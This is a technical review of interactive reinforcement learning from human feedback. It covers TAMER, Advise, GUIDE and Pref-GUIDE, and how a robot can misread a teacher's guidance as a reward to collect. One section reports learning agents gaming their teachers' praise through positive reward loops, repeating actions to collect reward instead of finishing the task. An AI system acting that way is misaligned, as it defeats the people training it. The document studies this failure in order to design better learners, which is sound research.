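In one of TAMER's failures, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added up into a large number. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying, the robot drove off. The reward was lower than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER reduced its estimate for staying to below its estimate for moving forward. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive signal makes the credited action more likely. This helps when the algorithm has credited the right action, but in the kitchen it means that every misplaced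 +1 does some harm.

### Advise and the unreliable label

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm, Advise, that treats each signal as a label of "right" or "wrong" on an action rather than as a quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this as treating feedback as evidence of the policy the teacher has in mind. Advise is therefore much like the learner in the toilet-training example that reads feedback as a message.

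Teachers make mistakes, so Advise includes a number C for the probability that a label is correct. If d is the number of "right" labels on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback and the teacher's errors are independent. Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. If C is 0.8, one "right" label raises the probability that the action is right from 0.5 to 0.8. A second raises it to 0.94, while one label of each kind leaves it at 0.5. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 0.5.

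Someone must decide which action a label belongs to before the formula can be applied. If the robot assigns the teacher's +1 to its last action, as is usual, it becomes 80% confident that putting the flour away was right, while its confidence in taking the bowl stays at 50%.

C handles bad labels only when they are random. A teacher who occasionally presses the wrong button will do so in different places, so the correct labels will eventually outnumber the errors. But when a teacher is guiding the robot, the bad labels come in the same place every time the robot gets stuck there. After three such presses, Advise assigns a 98% probability to the flour belonging on the shelf.

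Lowering C to 0.6 brings that down to 77%, so the robot is less sure of the wrong answer but still favors it. Reversing the answer would require a C below 0.5, and the robot would then take all the teacher's sincere feedback to mean its opposite. No single value of C can correct for a teacher who sometimes judges past actions and sometimes guides future ones.

A related algorithm called SABL, which MacGlashan and colleagues also describe, adds an estimate of how often a teacher gives explicit praise or criticism. This could help the kitchen robot when it takes the bowl and the teacher goes quiet. If it has learned that this teacher rarely comments on correct actions, it could count the silence as weak evidence for taking the bowl. But it would still count the +1 as evidence for putting the flour away.

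### Real-time feedback since 2024

Newer systems collect far more feedback than occasional button presses. In GUIDE (Zhang et al., 2024), a person continuously rates an agent between −1 and +1 while watching it learn. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes how the system uses these ratings. While the person is present, GUIDE adds each rating to the task reward. It also stores the rating with a short clip of behaviour, which consists of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. A neural network learns to predict the ratings from the clips and supplies them after the person leaves.

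Ji and Chen's method changes only this last stage. In GUIDE's recordings of 50 people supervising agents in three visual games, they found that the same person often gave similar clips very different ratings. They think people's standards shift during training, much as in the dog experiment. So they compare clips only within the same five seconds, when a person's standard should be fairly steady. Each five-second window has ten clips, which form 45 possible pairs. The clip with the higher rating wins each pair, but if the ratings differ by no more than 5% of the full range, the pair is a tie. A second network then learns a reward function that would explain these results.

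GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE both keep the retrospective assumption. They attach each rating to behaviour that has already happened and have no way to attach it to what the agent does next.

Comparing clips could make the kitchen error worse. Suppose the teacher rates the clip of the robot putting the flour away at +1, hoping to encourage it towards the bowl, and leaves the other nine clips in the window at 0, including the one in which it takes the bowl. The flour clip then ranks above each of the other nine in the comparisons, including the bowl clip. Q-learning and TAMER produced the same ranking by raising the estimate for the flour and leaving the bowl at 0, but training on the comparison between these two clips also lowers the bowl's reward.

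Guidance may also explain some of the inconsistency that Ji and Chen found. A person might rate a hesitant search highly to encourage the agent to keep going, then rate the same behaviour poorly a minute later to judge it. Ji and Chen's plots show that ratings of similar clips vary, but shifting standards, guidance, tiredness or any mixture of these could cause that variation.

Even so, Ji and Chen report that the method beats GUIDE's direct prediction of ratings when the feedback is good, and that a version combining many people's feedback beats rewards designed by experts on the harder games. So, at least in these games, an agent can learn a lot from people while assuming that they only judge the past. The combined version trains a separate model on each person's ratings and combines their predictions by vote to decide which clip is better. Voting removes errors that differ from person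 to person, such as lapses of attention. But if most people urge the agent on at the same point in the game, their models will make the same mistake, and voting won't remove it.

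## What happens when a robot treats praise or guidance as reward to collect?

A robot can credit a teacher's +1 to the wrong action, or it can treat the +1 as a reward to collect when the teacher meant it as a message. Either error alone can make the robot fail at a task such as baking a cake.

### When crediting the wrong action does no harm

Suppose the kitchen robot has correctly taken the flour off the shelf, and the teacher sends +1 to urge it towards the bowl. The algorithm credits the +1 to taking the flour out. The teacher would have been happy to praise that anyway, so the robot learns nothing false but misses a lesson about the bowl. If the robot is following the recipe and the teacher urges it on before every step, the algorithm credits each signal to the previous step, which was also right. Only the last step, putting the batter in the oven, gets no credit.

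Treating guidance as reward for the preceding action does harm when that action was a mistake, such as putting the flour away. A teacher has more reason to guide a robot that has gone wrong than one that is doing well, so the misplaced reward will probably fall on mistakes more often than it would by chance.

Crediting feedback to the wrong action can trap even a robot that doesn't try to collect reward. Suppose the teacher has sent one +1 as praise for taking the flour out and another, as guidance for the next action, just after the robot put it back. A TAMER robot, which ignores future reward, now rates taking the flour out highest when it is on the shelf and putting it back highest when it is on the counter. It therefore moves the flour back and forth until the teacher punishes it. A robot that reads signals as messages would do the same, because it would conclude that the teacher wants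 each of these actions in those situations.

### A loop worth more than the cake

Now take a robot that does look ahead and tries to collect reward. It picks up the flour and puts it back, and each time the teacher sends +1 to urge it towards the bowl. The robot gets +1 on every second action. With a discount factor of 0.75, the value of this loop just before each reward is

1 + 0.75² + 0.75⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.75²), or about 2.29.

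If the teacher gives a single +1, only when the cake is finished, that reward is worth at most 1, and its discounted value is only 0.42 when the flour is on the counter and four actions remain. The robot therefore earns more reward by never baking. In Q-learning, the effect of a single misplaced reward would fade if the teacher stayed silent afterwards, but this teacher has reason to keep pressing because the robot still hasn't taken the bowl.

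Ordinary praise can create the same problem. Suppose the teacher judges only past actions, and does so perfectly, giving +1 for each correct step and 0 for anything else. The robot has just earned +1 for picking up the tray of batter. Putting the tray in the oven earns 1 and ends the task. Putting it back on the counter earns 0, but the robot can then pick it up for another +1, and can do this repeatedly. Putting the tray back is worth 0.75 × 2.29, or 1.71, which is more than the 1 for using the oven, so the robot keeps putting the tray down and picking it up instead of finishing the task.

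| Discount factor | Value of using the oven | Value of putting the tray down and picking it up forever | Punishment for putting it down that would break the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | None needed |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.71 | More than 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | More than 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | More than 0.97 |

A teacher could also break the loop by giving a much larger reward for finishing. But at a discount factor of 0.99, that reward would have to be about 50 times the usual praise, and at a discount factor of 1, no finite reward would be enough.

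The top row shows that a net gain does not always trap the robot. In 2019, Ho and colleagues proved a general result that accounts for this. A reward-maximising learner will not learn what the teacher wants if the teacher's feedback follows a fixed pattern and some loop that departs from the wanted behaviour is worth more than the wanted behaviour from the same starting point. This is because such a learner, by definition, ends up with whatever is worth most.

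### Collecting more reward and doing worse

Designers of hand-written reward functions had already encountered positive loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) argued that human trainers make these loops especially likely because they reward generously. They reexamined the rewards given by 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, either to play Tetris or to drive the simulated car out of its valley. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

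Knox and Stone then had a reinforcement learner maximise the rewards predicted by the models that TAMER had learned from the 19 car trainers. They tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, with 4,000 attempts at each. By the end, with a discount factor of 1, the car ran out of time on every attempt under all 19 models. At 0.99 it did so under 18. Yet under every model it collected more predicted reward at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched the car under five of the models, and each time it was going round in a loop.

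These trainers had taught an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded one that also counted future reward differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, trained a simulated robot live to cross a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot used one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1), so each group had only seven to ten people. Training stopped once the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

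Fewer robots succeeded at higher discount factors. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006), and a fairly unlikely one for the difference between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03). The groups were too small to tell whether 0.7 is worse than 0.

The reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive loop. Even among the people who gave mostly negative reward, half had created one. At a discount factor of 1, any of these loops is enough to keep a reward-maximising robot from the goal. At lower discount factors, the goal may still be worth more than the loop, so a robot using one of these 35 models would not necessarily fail to reach it.

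The experiment cannot show whether a loop came from praise or from misplaced guidance. The algorithm credited each key press to moves made 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. If a trainer pressed the reward key to urge the robot round the next corner, the credit went to a move the robot had already made.

### A task that never ends

A robot that collects reward avoids the goal because reaching it ends the reward. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, therefore distinguish tasks made up of separate episodes from continuing tasks, which go on indefinitely. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) turned the grid into a continuing task. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start, and the algorithm treated this as one more move.

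They used the VI-TAMER algorithm. It learns to predict the trainer's rewards as TAMER does, then uses those predictions to plan ahead, recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per move. In the continuing task, robots generally did well with any discount factor below 1, and the exact value made little difference. Knox and Stone describe the group with a discount factor of 0.99 as the first known case of an agent learning successfully from human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

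In the kitchen example, this makes finishing the cake the better choice. Suppose a new cake begins as soon as the last one goes into the oven, and the teacher praises every correct step. A robot that bakes cake after cake gets +1 on every action, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4. Picking up the tray and putting it down still brings +1 only on every second action, so it is worth at most 2.29.

This works only if the robot earns nothing for putting the flour back. Suppose the teacher praises the robot for taking the flour out, then sends guidance just after it puts the flour back. If the algorithm credits that guidance to putting the flour back, moving the flour back and forth also earns +1 on every action and is also worth 4, so the robot has no reason to prefer baking. A continuing task removes the incentive to avoid the goal, but it does not correct signals that the algorithm has credited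 to the wrong action.

The method also has trouble with larger tasks. VI-TAMER can recalculate every square because there are only 30. Many algorithms instead concentrate on situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone gave their agents this local bias, the agents did worse in continuing tasks, apparently because the trainers gave positive reward so generously. The biased agents still did better in continuing tasks than in episodic ones in both experiments that compared them, but only one of the differences was statistically significant.

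### Do people mean their rewards as incentives?

Knox and Stone's results show what trainers' rewards do to a robot that collects them, but not whether the trainers expected the robot to collect them. The two learners that Ho and colleagues contrast, a reward-maximiser and an action-signaller, give a way to find out. The reward-maximiser adds up the teacher's signals, f₀, f₁ and so on, with the usual discounting. The action-signaller uses the same signals to update its belief in each policy π that the teacher might want:

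P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₀ | π) × P(f₁ | π) × …

In the version that Ho and colleagues tested in 2019, the weight given to feedback f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matches the policy and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it does not. A full reward of 1 therefore favours the action being correct by about 7.4 to 1, while a response of 0 counts equally both ways. A second reward for the same action makes the learner more certain that the action is correct, but the learner does not accumulate rewards, so it would gain nothing by picking up the tray again.

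Ho and colleagues' dog-training task can show whether a teacher is providing an incentive or marking correct actions. On a three-by-three grid, the dog starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the house in the top right by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four squares are garden. A teacher providing an incentive should reward the dog mainly for entering the house. A teacher marking correct actions will reward every step along the path, which may create a positive loop, where the dog gains more reward than it loses by going up, up and right, then down through the garden and left, back to the start.

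Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that 36 of the 39 people who rated isolated steps gave ratings that added up to a positive total around this loop. The average total was 1.20, where 1 was the largest reward for a single step. The raters had no next step to guide, so judging past actions is enough to create positive loops.

When the researchers asked, 35 of the 39 participants said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. So most participants did not seem to think the scoldings in the loop would outweigh the praise. The type of reward also made little difference. In a later version, 40 people used a scale of physical treatment, from an electric shock to a biscuit, and another 40 used only scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the physical group created a positive loop, as did 35 in the verbal group.

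These ratings might only describe how people begin to teach. If people praised the dog less as it improved, the loop's positive total could disappear by the time it mattered. In 2015, 37 people taught a dog that was scripted to improve over several game days and then walk round the loop on the last day. The average total was still positive, at 0.67, but only 24 of the 37 gave a positive total. In 2019, another 41 people taught a dog that first performed perfectly for seven straight days, and the average total was 0.19, which is not clearly different from zero.

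People reduce their rewards as a learner improves, as someone setting incentives should, but they do it slowly. Even after the seven perfect days, a correct step before the last one earned about 0.43 on average, so a learner might still collect reward through shorter loops, which the scripted dog never tried.

### Teachers whose rewards a learner exploits

The scripted dogs did not respond to feedback, so they could not take advantage of their trainers. In their final set of experiments, Ho and colleagues had 540 people train learners that did respond. Each person taught one of six algorithms, four of which maximised reward and two of which treated feedback as a message. The participants were split evenly across three experiments. In one, the virtual dogs sometimes acted at random, and in another they never did. The third replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who had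 to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

People were much better at teaching the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as messages. The reward-maximisers learned to stay on the path but often failed to go into the house, because they could get more praise by turning back. Reward-maximisers that planned ahead were better at collecting reward, but they were generally harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error.

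The teachers did not cut the rewards that the learner was exploiting. Ho and colleagues compared feedback on the same three correct steps across the six algorithms and found no sign that people reduced their feedback more for reward-maximisers. In the experiment with randomly exploring dogs, people gave slightly more reward to the dogs that planned ahead, which were exploiting their teachers most effectively.

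Ho and colleagues also wrote a simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house by the path, and punished walking backwards or into the garden. It successfully taught all six algorithms, including those that treated feedback as messages, so the human teachers failed because of the way they gave rewards.

In 2012, Knox and Stone had seen some signs that trainers adapt. Trainers whose robots had higher discount factors gave a smaller proportion of positive reward, and one of them reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. But a robot that behaves badly gives its trainer more to punish, so this proportion can fall even if the trainer's approach stays the same. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing feedback only on correct steps, so their result is better evidence that people do not adapt.

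However, this evidence is about beginners. Training lasted at most ten game days of ten steps each, so nobody gave more than 100 signals, and the instructions did not explain how the algorithm would use them. Someone who trained the same robot for weeks, or who knew that the robot chose actions to collect praise, might well learn to withhold it.

### Is praise a special kind of signal?

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, offer a theoretical reason for people to teach this way, based on the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, while walking to the shop that sells it has value only because of what comes later. They argue that praise works best as information about value, and that a learner who treats it as rewarding in itself will misunderstand it.

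One of their examples is a toddler who is struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then has to leave, and the child keeps trying until the box opens. In another, a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work. If the toddler and the student wanted only praise, they should give up when it ended, just as an animal stops visiting a place where it no longer finds food. A Q-learning robot that treats silence as a reward of 0 does give up in this way after its teacher goes home.

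This is a good argument about how a learner ought to treat praise, but the examples are weak evidence of how people learn. The child may have wanted whatever was in the box, and the student may have kept writing clearly out of habit. In their 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether people and animals recognise a teacher's rewards as messages.

The mother's smile could also refer to more than one moment. Ho and colleagues interpret it as a message that the child is on her way to opening the box, which expresses approval of her efforts so far and encourages her to try again. Their action-signalling learner can represent only the approval, because it treats every signal as feedback on the action just taken.

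### The case for treating feedback as reward

Knox and Stone give a good reason to keep trying to make reward-maximising robots work. A robot that looks ahead can learn what the goal is, not just which actions the trainer approves of. If someone blocks its usual route, it can find another, and it may discover a better route than the trainer knew about. With a discount factor of 0, the trainer has to teach every step. Knox and Stone tested this using the training data from their continuing task and found evidence that higher discount factors helped trainers convey where the goal was.

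A robot can have this advantage without treating feedback as reward. One of Ho and colleagues' two action-signalling learners assumed that the teacher's target policy was the best one for some assignment of +1, 0 or −1 to each square, which narrowed 2,592 possible policies to 398. It used praise as evidence of what the teacher wanted, a form of reward inference, rather than adding the praise up. It learned more slowly than the other action-signalling learner because it initially tended to treat the path squares as valuable in themselves, but people could still teach it the task.

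Another defence is that real learners have reasons not to keep repeating a loop of actions. Ho and colleagues assumed that their dogs had no wants of their own, but a real dog might prefer to save its energy. A designer can give a robot a similar preference by penalising every action. In the kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.75, a penalty of 0.25 per action reduces the value of putting the tray in the oven to 0.75 and the value of the tray loop to 0.71, so the robot finishes the cake.

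The right penalty depends on how generous the teacher is, which the designer has to guess. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would have to be almost half the size of the praise. A penalty helps even less when the robot has received +1 both for taking the flour out and for putting it back. To stop that loop from yielding a net reward, the penalty would have to be as large as the praise, and the robot would then gain nothing from the correct steps either.

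## How can a robot accept guidance about its next action?

A teacher with only one button has to use it both to judge the robot's last action and to suggest the next one. After their first experiment with the simulated robot Sophie, Thomaz and Breazeal added a second control for guidance. Players could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, which the instructions explained as "Pay attention to this!" They still sent rewards with the left button, but could no longer attach a reward to a particular object.

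### A separate click for guidance

Thomaz describes Sophie's new routine in her thesis. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player clicks on an object in that time, Sophie chooses at random among the actions that involve it. Otherwise it chooses according to its estimated values, as before. It then acts, pauses for a reward, and credits any reward to the action it has just taken.

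In the kitchen example, the robot has put the flour away and is waiting. The teacher clicks on the bowl, the robot takes it, and the teacher presses +1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for taking the bowl rises from 0 to 0.3, and the estimate for putting the flour away stays at 0.

The click steers the robot once but doesn't change its estimates. The robot learns from the reward that follows. If the teacher clicks on the bowl but forgets to reward the robot for taking it, the robot will need another click next time. For the same reason, a mistaken click does little lasting harm unless it leads straight to an accident.

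Thomaz tested the click herself by training 20 agents, ten with it and ten without, on a shortened task that left out the stirring. She gave every agent one reward or punishment after each action. Where the click was available, she also used it to point to the right object at every opportunity. She then compared 17 untrained players who had only rewards with 11 who had both rewards and the click.

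| Average needed to learn the task | Thomaz, rewards only | Thomaz, with clicks | Players, rewards only | Players, with clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816 | 368 |
| Attempts at the cake | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

These differences are all unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01 or lower for each). With clicks, the players' robots also spent 72% of their time in states on a fairly direct route to the cake, compared with 60% without.

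### How much of the gain comes from avoiding misread rewards?

The players who could click needed 55% fewer actions. A click also gives the robot information that a reward doesn't, so this difference doesn't show how much is lost by treating guidance as reward. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a yes-or-no judgement carries one bit of information, while naming one of eight actions carries three.

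Thomaz's own sessions show how much this extra information helps when no rewards are misplaced. She knew how the algorithm worked and used every reward in both conditions to judge the last action, yet the click still reduced the number of actions needed by 39%. The reduction for untrained players was 55%, and some of it may have come from fewer misplaced rewards. But they were teaching a longer task with less skill, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure that benefit.

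The comparison between players has other weaknesses. Thomaz recruited the 11 guidance players after the first experiment instead of assigning people to the two groups at random. She also added the click and removed object rewards at the same time. Players who had the click may still have used some ordinary rewards as guidance, which the log could not show.

Thomaz argues that fewer failures would matter especially for a physical robot, which might not survive many. The players' robots failed fewer times in total when guided, but failures fell proportionally less than actions did. On these averages, the guided robots failed about 3.2 times per 100 actions and the unguided ones about 2.3 times. Nearly all the failures came before the first success, so a robot that learns quickly spends a larger share of its training in that early stage.

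### Guidance on physical robots

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same method on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It sat at a table and learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups. The teacher watched through a webcam and could click one of five regions to narrow the robot's 11 possible actions to between two and five.

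Suay and Chernova used an easy version of the task with 360 possible states and a hard version with 6,480. In the easy version, guidance reduced the average training time from 18 minutes to 14 and the number of actions from about 135 to 82. In the hard version, it reduced the time from 55 minutes to 31 and the number of actions from about 367 to 201. But each average comes from only three runs, and the teacher was always a researcher who had practised a great deal. The results show that the method can work on a physical robot, but not how well other people would use it.

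The total reward the teacher gave was positive with guidance and negative without it. The teacher followed the same rules in every run, so the totals differed because the guided robot made fewer mistakes. The balance of praise and criticism therefore depends partly on the teacher's other controls, which matters when interpreting the general preference for praise described earlier.

The physical robot was also slow. Each action took nearly ten seconds in the hard version. In early trials with Thomaz's original method of choosing actions, even the easy version took more than 80 minutes. Suay and Chernova instead made the robot choose its best-rated action most of the time and act randomly less often as training went on.

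They never let a click narrow the choice to a single action, because the robot would then only copy its teacher. Bignold and colleagues warn that if a teacher wrongly steers a robot away from an action, the robot may never try it and so never discover that it was the best one.

*Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert et al., 2020) extends the idea to several kinds of human input. The robot already has basic skills and learns what order to use them in. It also has a measure of its confidence in itself. One part of the system learns from rewards, another handles human advice, and a third selects the action. In the kitchen, this separation would let advice about the bowl influence the robot's choice without becoming a reward for putting the flour away.

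### Are people better at guiding than judging?

Bignold and colleagues asked 20 university students with no background in machine learning to train the simulated car that must rock its way out of a valley. Ten could agree or disagree with the car's last action, and the other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right next. Everyone first heard how to solve the task. At each step they had half a second to press a key, but they could change this time limit.

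The students who suggested actions were about twice as accurate, measured against the known best action in each state, and this difference is far too large to be due to chance. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037) and on nearly twice the proportion of steps (p = 0.11). The difference in proportion isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but Bignold and colleagues treat it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their other results.

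Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains the difference. The best action for the car usually stays the same for several steps, so a suggestion to accelerate right will probably still be correct if it arrives one step late. But an untrained car chooses actions almost at random, so a late "agree" may be applied to an action the student disliked.

Some of the inaccurate judgements may also have been guidance. A student might have pressed "agree" to encourage the car to keep building up speed, even if its last action was wrong, and the analysis would count this as a mistake. These students had no other way to tell the car what to do. About 66% of their judgements were positive, close to the 70% that Sophie's teachers gave, which is a high share for a beginner that often chooses badly.

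The study can't show which kind of advice people would choose, because each student could give only one. It also doesn't show that a learner benefits more from suggestions than from judgements. For that claim, Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the Advise algorithm with TAMER, and they describe Advise as learning from recommended actions. But in *Policy Shaping*, Advise learns from judgements, as TAMER does, so the comparison is between two ways of using judgements.

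### Judging an action before the robot takes it

A robot can also announce its next action so that people can judge it. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) did this with the humanoid Nexi, which could move forward or back, turn left or right, or stay still. As Nexi carried out one action, it said the name of the next. The trainer had two buttons for judging the current action and two more for judging the announced one.

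They had noticed in informal tests of TAMER that people sometimes gave feedback on actions the robot hadn't taken yet. They compare this to shouting at a child who is walking towards a busy street, where the shout responds to what the child seems about to do. A robot that can learn from such warnings can learn to avoid a harmful action without taking it first.

Nexi kept a second list, of recently announced actions, and divided signals from the new buttons among them, just as TAMER divides ordinary signals among recent actions. Each resulting training example paired a planned action with the state in which the robot expected to take it. The robot used both these and the ordinary examples to learn a single model of what the trainer approved of.

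Suppose the kitchen robot says "bowl" while it is putting the flour away, and the teacher presses the "good plan" button. The robot records approval for taking the bowl when the flour is on the shelf, and learns nothing about putting the flour away. If it had announced that action first, the teacher could have objected before the mistake happened.

Announcing the next action solves the timing problem. The person's signal comes after the announcement, so the robot can treat it as a judgement of the announcement and keep TAMER's usual allowance for reaction time.

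The design requires the robot to predict its next state correctly and to move slowly enough to describe its plans. It also requires the teacher to press the right pair of buttons while following two actions at once. A teacher who rejects "left" hasn't indicated which of the other four actions would be right, whereas one who clicks on the bowl immediately shows the robot what to work with.

Knox and colleagues taught Nexi to face its trainer and to keep its distance, and taught a simulated version to follow or avoid a person. These demonstrations show that TAMER can train such a robot, but the researchers didn't compare training with and without announcements. They left that comparison for later work, along with replacing the separate buttons with speech and using the trainer's tone of voice to tell which action a comment is about.

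### Showing what the robot is considering

Sophie can also signal its next action less explicitly, through its gaze. In an online version of the game, Sophie looks for one second at the object involved in each action whose estimated value is close to the highest. It looks at only one object before acting if one action is clearly rated highest, but if actions involving the flour, the bowl and the tray have similar values, it looks at all three, and the player can see that this would be a good time to click.

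Thomaz compared players who saw Sophie gaze this way with players who could click but saw no gaze, 53 people in all. Players who saw the gaze gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more options, compared with 36% for the other group. They gave 79% of their guidance when it had three or fewer options, compared with 85% for the other group. Both differences were statistically significant on one-sided tests.

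These categories overlap because both include moments with exactly three options. Guidance at moments with one or two options fell from 64% to 52% of the total, while guidance at moments with four or five rose from 15% to 21%.

Thomaz concludes that gaze helped people match their guidance to what the robot needed. That is plausible, but gaze also changed how long people had to click. Sophie spent five seconds looking when she was considering five objects, and one second when she had one favourite. Without gaze, the wait was always 1.5 seconds. People may have given more guidance at uncertain moments partly because they had more time. A fairer test would give the group without gaze the same varying pauses. The experiment also measured when people gave guidance, not whether Sophie learned faster as a result.

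In a related experiment by Thomaz, people taught Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face, the names of three buttons and then had it use them. In one condition, Leonardo used gaze and other cues to show what it was attending to, so people could see when it was looking at the wrong button. Without those cues, they found out only when they asked it to do something. In sessions with at least two errors, people finished in 112 seconds on average with the cues and 293 seconds without them (p = 0.008). The task involved names rather than rewards, but it shows how much time people can save when they can see that a robot has misunderstood.

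### What should a robot do after "no"?

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argued in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007) that negative feedback concerns both what the robot just did and what the person wants next. If the teacher sends −1 after the robot puts the flour away, the robot should value that action less and probably also take the flour out again.

Sophie's "undo" rule treats negative reward as both feedback on the last action and guidance for the next. After a reward below −0.25, the robot lowers its estimate for the last action and then reverses the action if it can. It turns back, puts down what it picked up, or picks up what it put down. It can't undo actions that use one object on another, such as adding eggs to flour.

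Thomaz tested the rule with 97 people who trained Sophie online, some with undo and some without. With undo, the robot failed an average of 4.4 times instead of 6.9, and 3.9 times instead of 6.4 before its first success. It needed 165 actions instead of 209 to bake its first cake. Training also took fewer actions in total, 224 instead of 256, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095).

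Undo is a useful response to criticism, but its success doesn't prove that people mean "go back" when they criticise, because moving away from trouble might reduce failures whatever the teacher meant. People may have given few negative rewards in the first experiment because they couldn't see Sophie respond to them, but the results don't show whether people criticised it more once they could.

The undo rule can also go wrong when the teacher means the negative signal as guidance. Suppose the robot has correctly taken the bowl, and the teacher sends −1 because it is now turning towards the wrong ingredient. If the robot hasn't yet completed another action, it puts the bowl back. The rule is based on the assumptions that criticism is about the last action and that the robot should reverse that action. It doesn't help with the +1 in the original example, because Sophie still treats positive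 rewards as judgements of past actions.

When a person criticised its attempt at a whole task, Thomaz's robot Leonardo stayed where it was and waited for the person to lead it through the remaining steps. This suits a robot that has stopped too early, but undoing the last action is better for one that has taken a wrong step. Thomaz expects a good learner to need both responses, so it must also work out which one the teacher wants.

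### Advice as a head start

The designs above change how the teacher and robot communicate, whereas Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, change the robot's calculations. They assume the robot already has a reward for the task, such as 10 points for putting the batter in the oven. An adviser supplies a function Φ(s, a), which gives a higher number to a recommended action a in state s. The robot then receives an extra reward F based on how Φ changes from step to step.

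In look-ahead advice, the extra reward compares the current action with the next one, a′, in the next state, s′:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The robot chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is its learned estimate. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, and Φ is 1 for taking the bowl when the flour is on the shelf and 0 for everything else. When the flour is on the shelf, taking the bowl totals 1 and every other action totals 0, so the robot takes the bowl the first time, without having to try it by chance.

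The extra reward for following this advice is −1, which keeps the robot from treating the advice as praise and repeating the action to collect reward. With a discount factor of 0.75, putting the bowl down again earns 0.75 if the robot takes it next, and taking it earns another −1. If the robot does this forever, the discounted extra rewards add up to −1, the same as for taking the bowl once and moving on to an action with no advice attached, so the robot gains nothing from the loop.

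The guarantee follows from the learning rule. Write T for the total, Q + Φ. With the extra reward included, the rule changes Q(s, a) by

α[r + γT(s′, a′) − T(s, a)]

where r is the ordinary task reward. Since Φ doesn't change, T changes by the same amount as Q. This is just the ordinary learning rule applied to T, which starts at Φ instead of 0. Look-ahead advice is therefore a head start. If the ordinary rule would eventually find the best behaviour from any starting estimates, it will still do so, although bad advice can slow it down.

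Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one, written here as s₋ and a₋:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ

The robot now chooses by Q alone. If it happens to take the bowl after an action with no advice, it receives an extra reward of 1. Its next action then brings a penalty of 1/0.75, or 1.33, which has a discounted value of 1 and cancels the gain. The advice has no effect until the robot tries the recommended action. In this respect, look-back advice works like feedback on a past action, while look-ahead advice works like guidance.

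The guarantee for look-back advice is weaker. If the robot follows a fixed policy, all its extra rewards from now on add up to −Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, whatever it does next. The values of all actions in the current state therefore shift by the same amount on average, so their ranking stays the same. But a learning robot's policy keeps changing, so its estimates for different actions may reflect different histories. The argument also requires a learning rule that evaluates the actions the robot actually takes, and standard Q-learning does not do this.

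Look-ahead advice is useful for a robot with human teachers because the robot can recover when the designer misinterprets their feedback. If the designer wrongly treats the teacher's +1 as advice to put the flour away, the robot will at first favor that action too much. The effect wears off as the robot learns how to earn the 10 points for the cake. A robot whose only reward comes from the teacher's button has no separate reward to correct the error.

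The guarantee above also assumes that the advice stays fixed, although later researchers have extended the theory to advice that changes during learning. Using the formulas also requires knowing which action the advice recommends. A click on the bowl narrows down the possibilities, but the designer has to guess which action a +1 alone recommends.

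## Do people compare robot behaviours by what happened or by where it leads?

When a teacher gives a robot feedback by pressing a button, it is unclear which moment they meant. A designer can avoid much of this ambiguity by showing a person two short recordings of the robot and asking which is better. The person answers after watching both, so the answer is about the behaviour in those clips. It is still unclear whether the person judged only by what happened in each clip or also by where it led.

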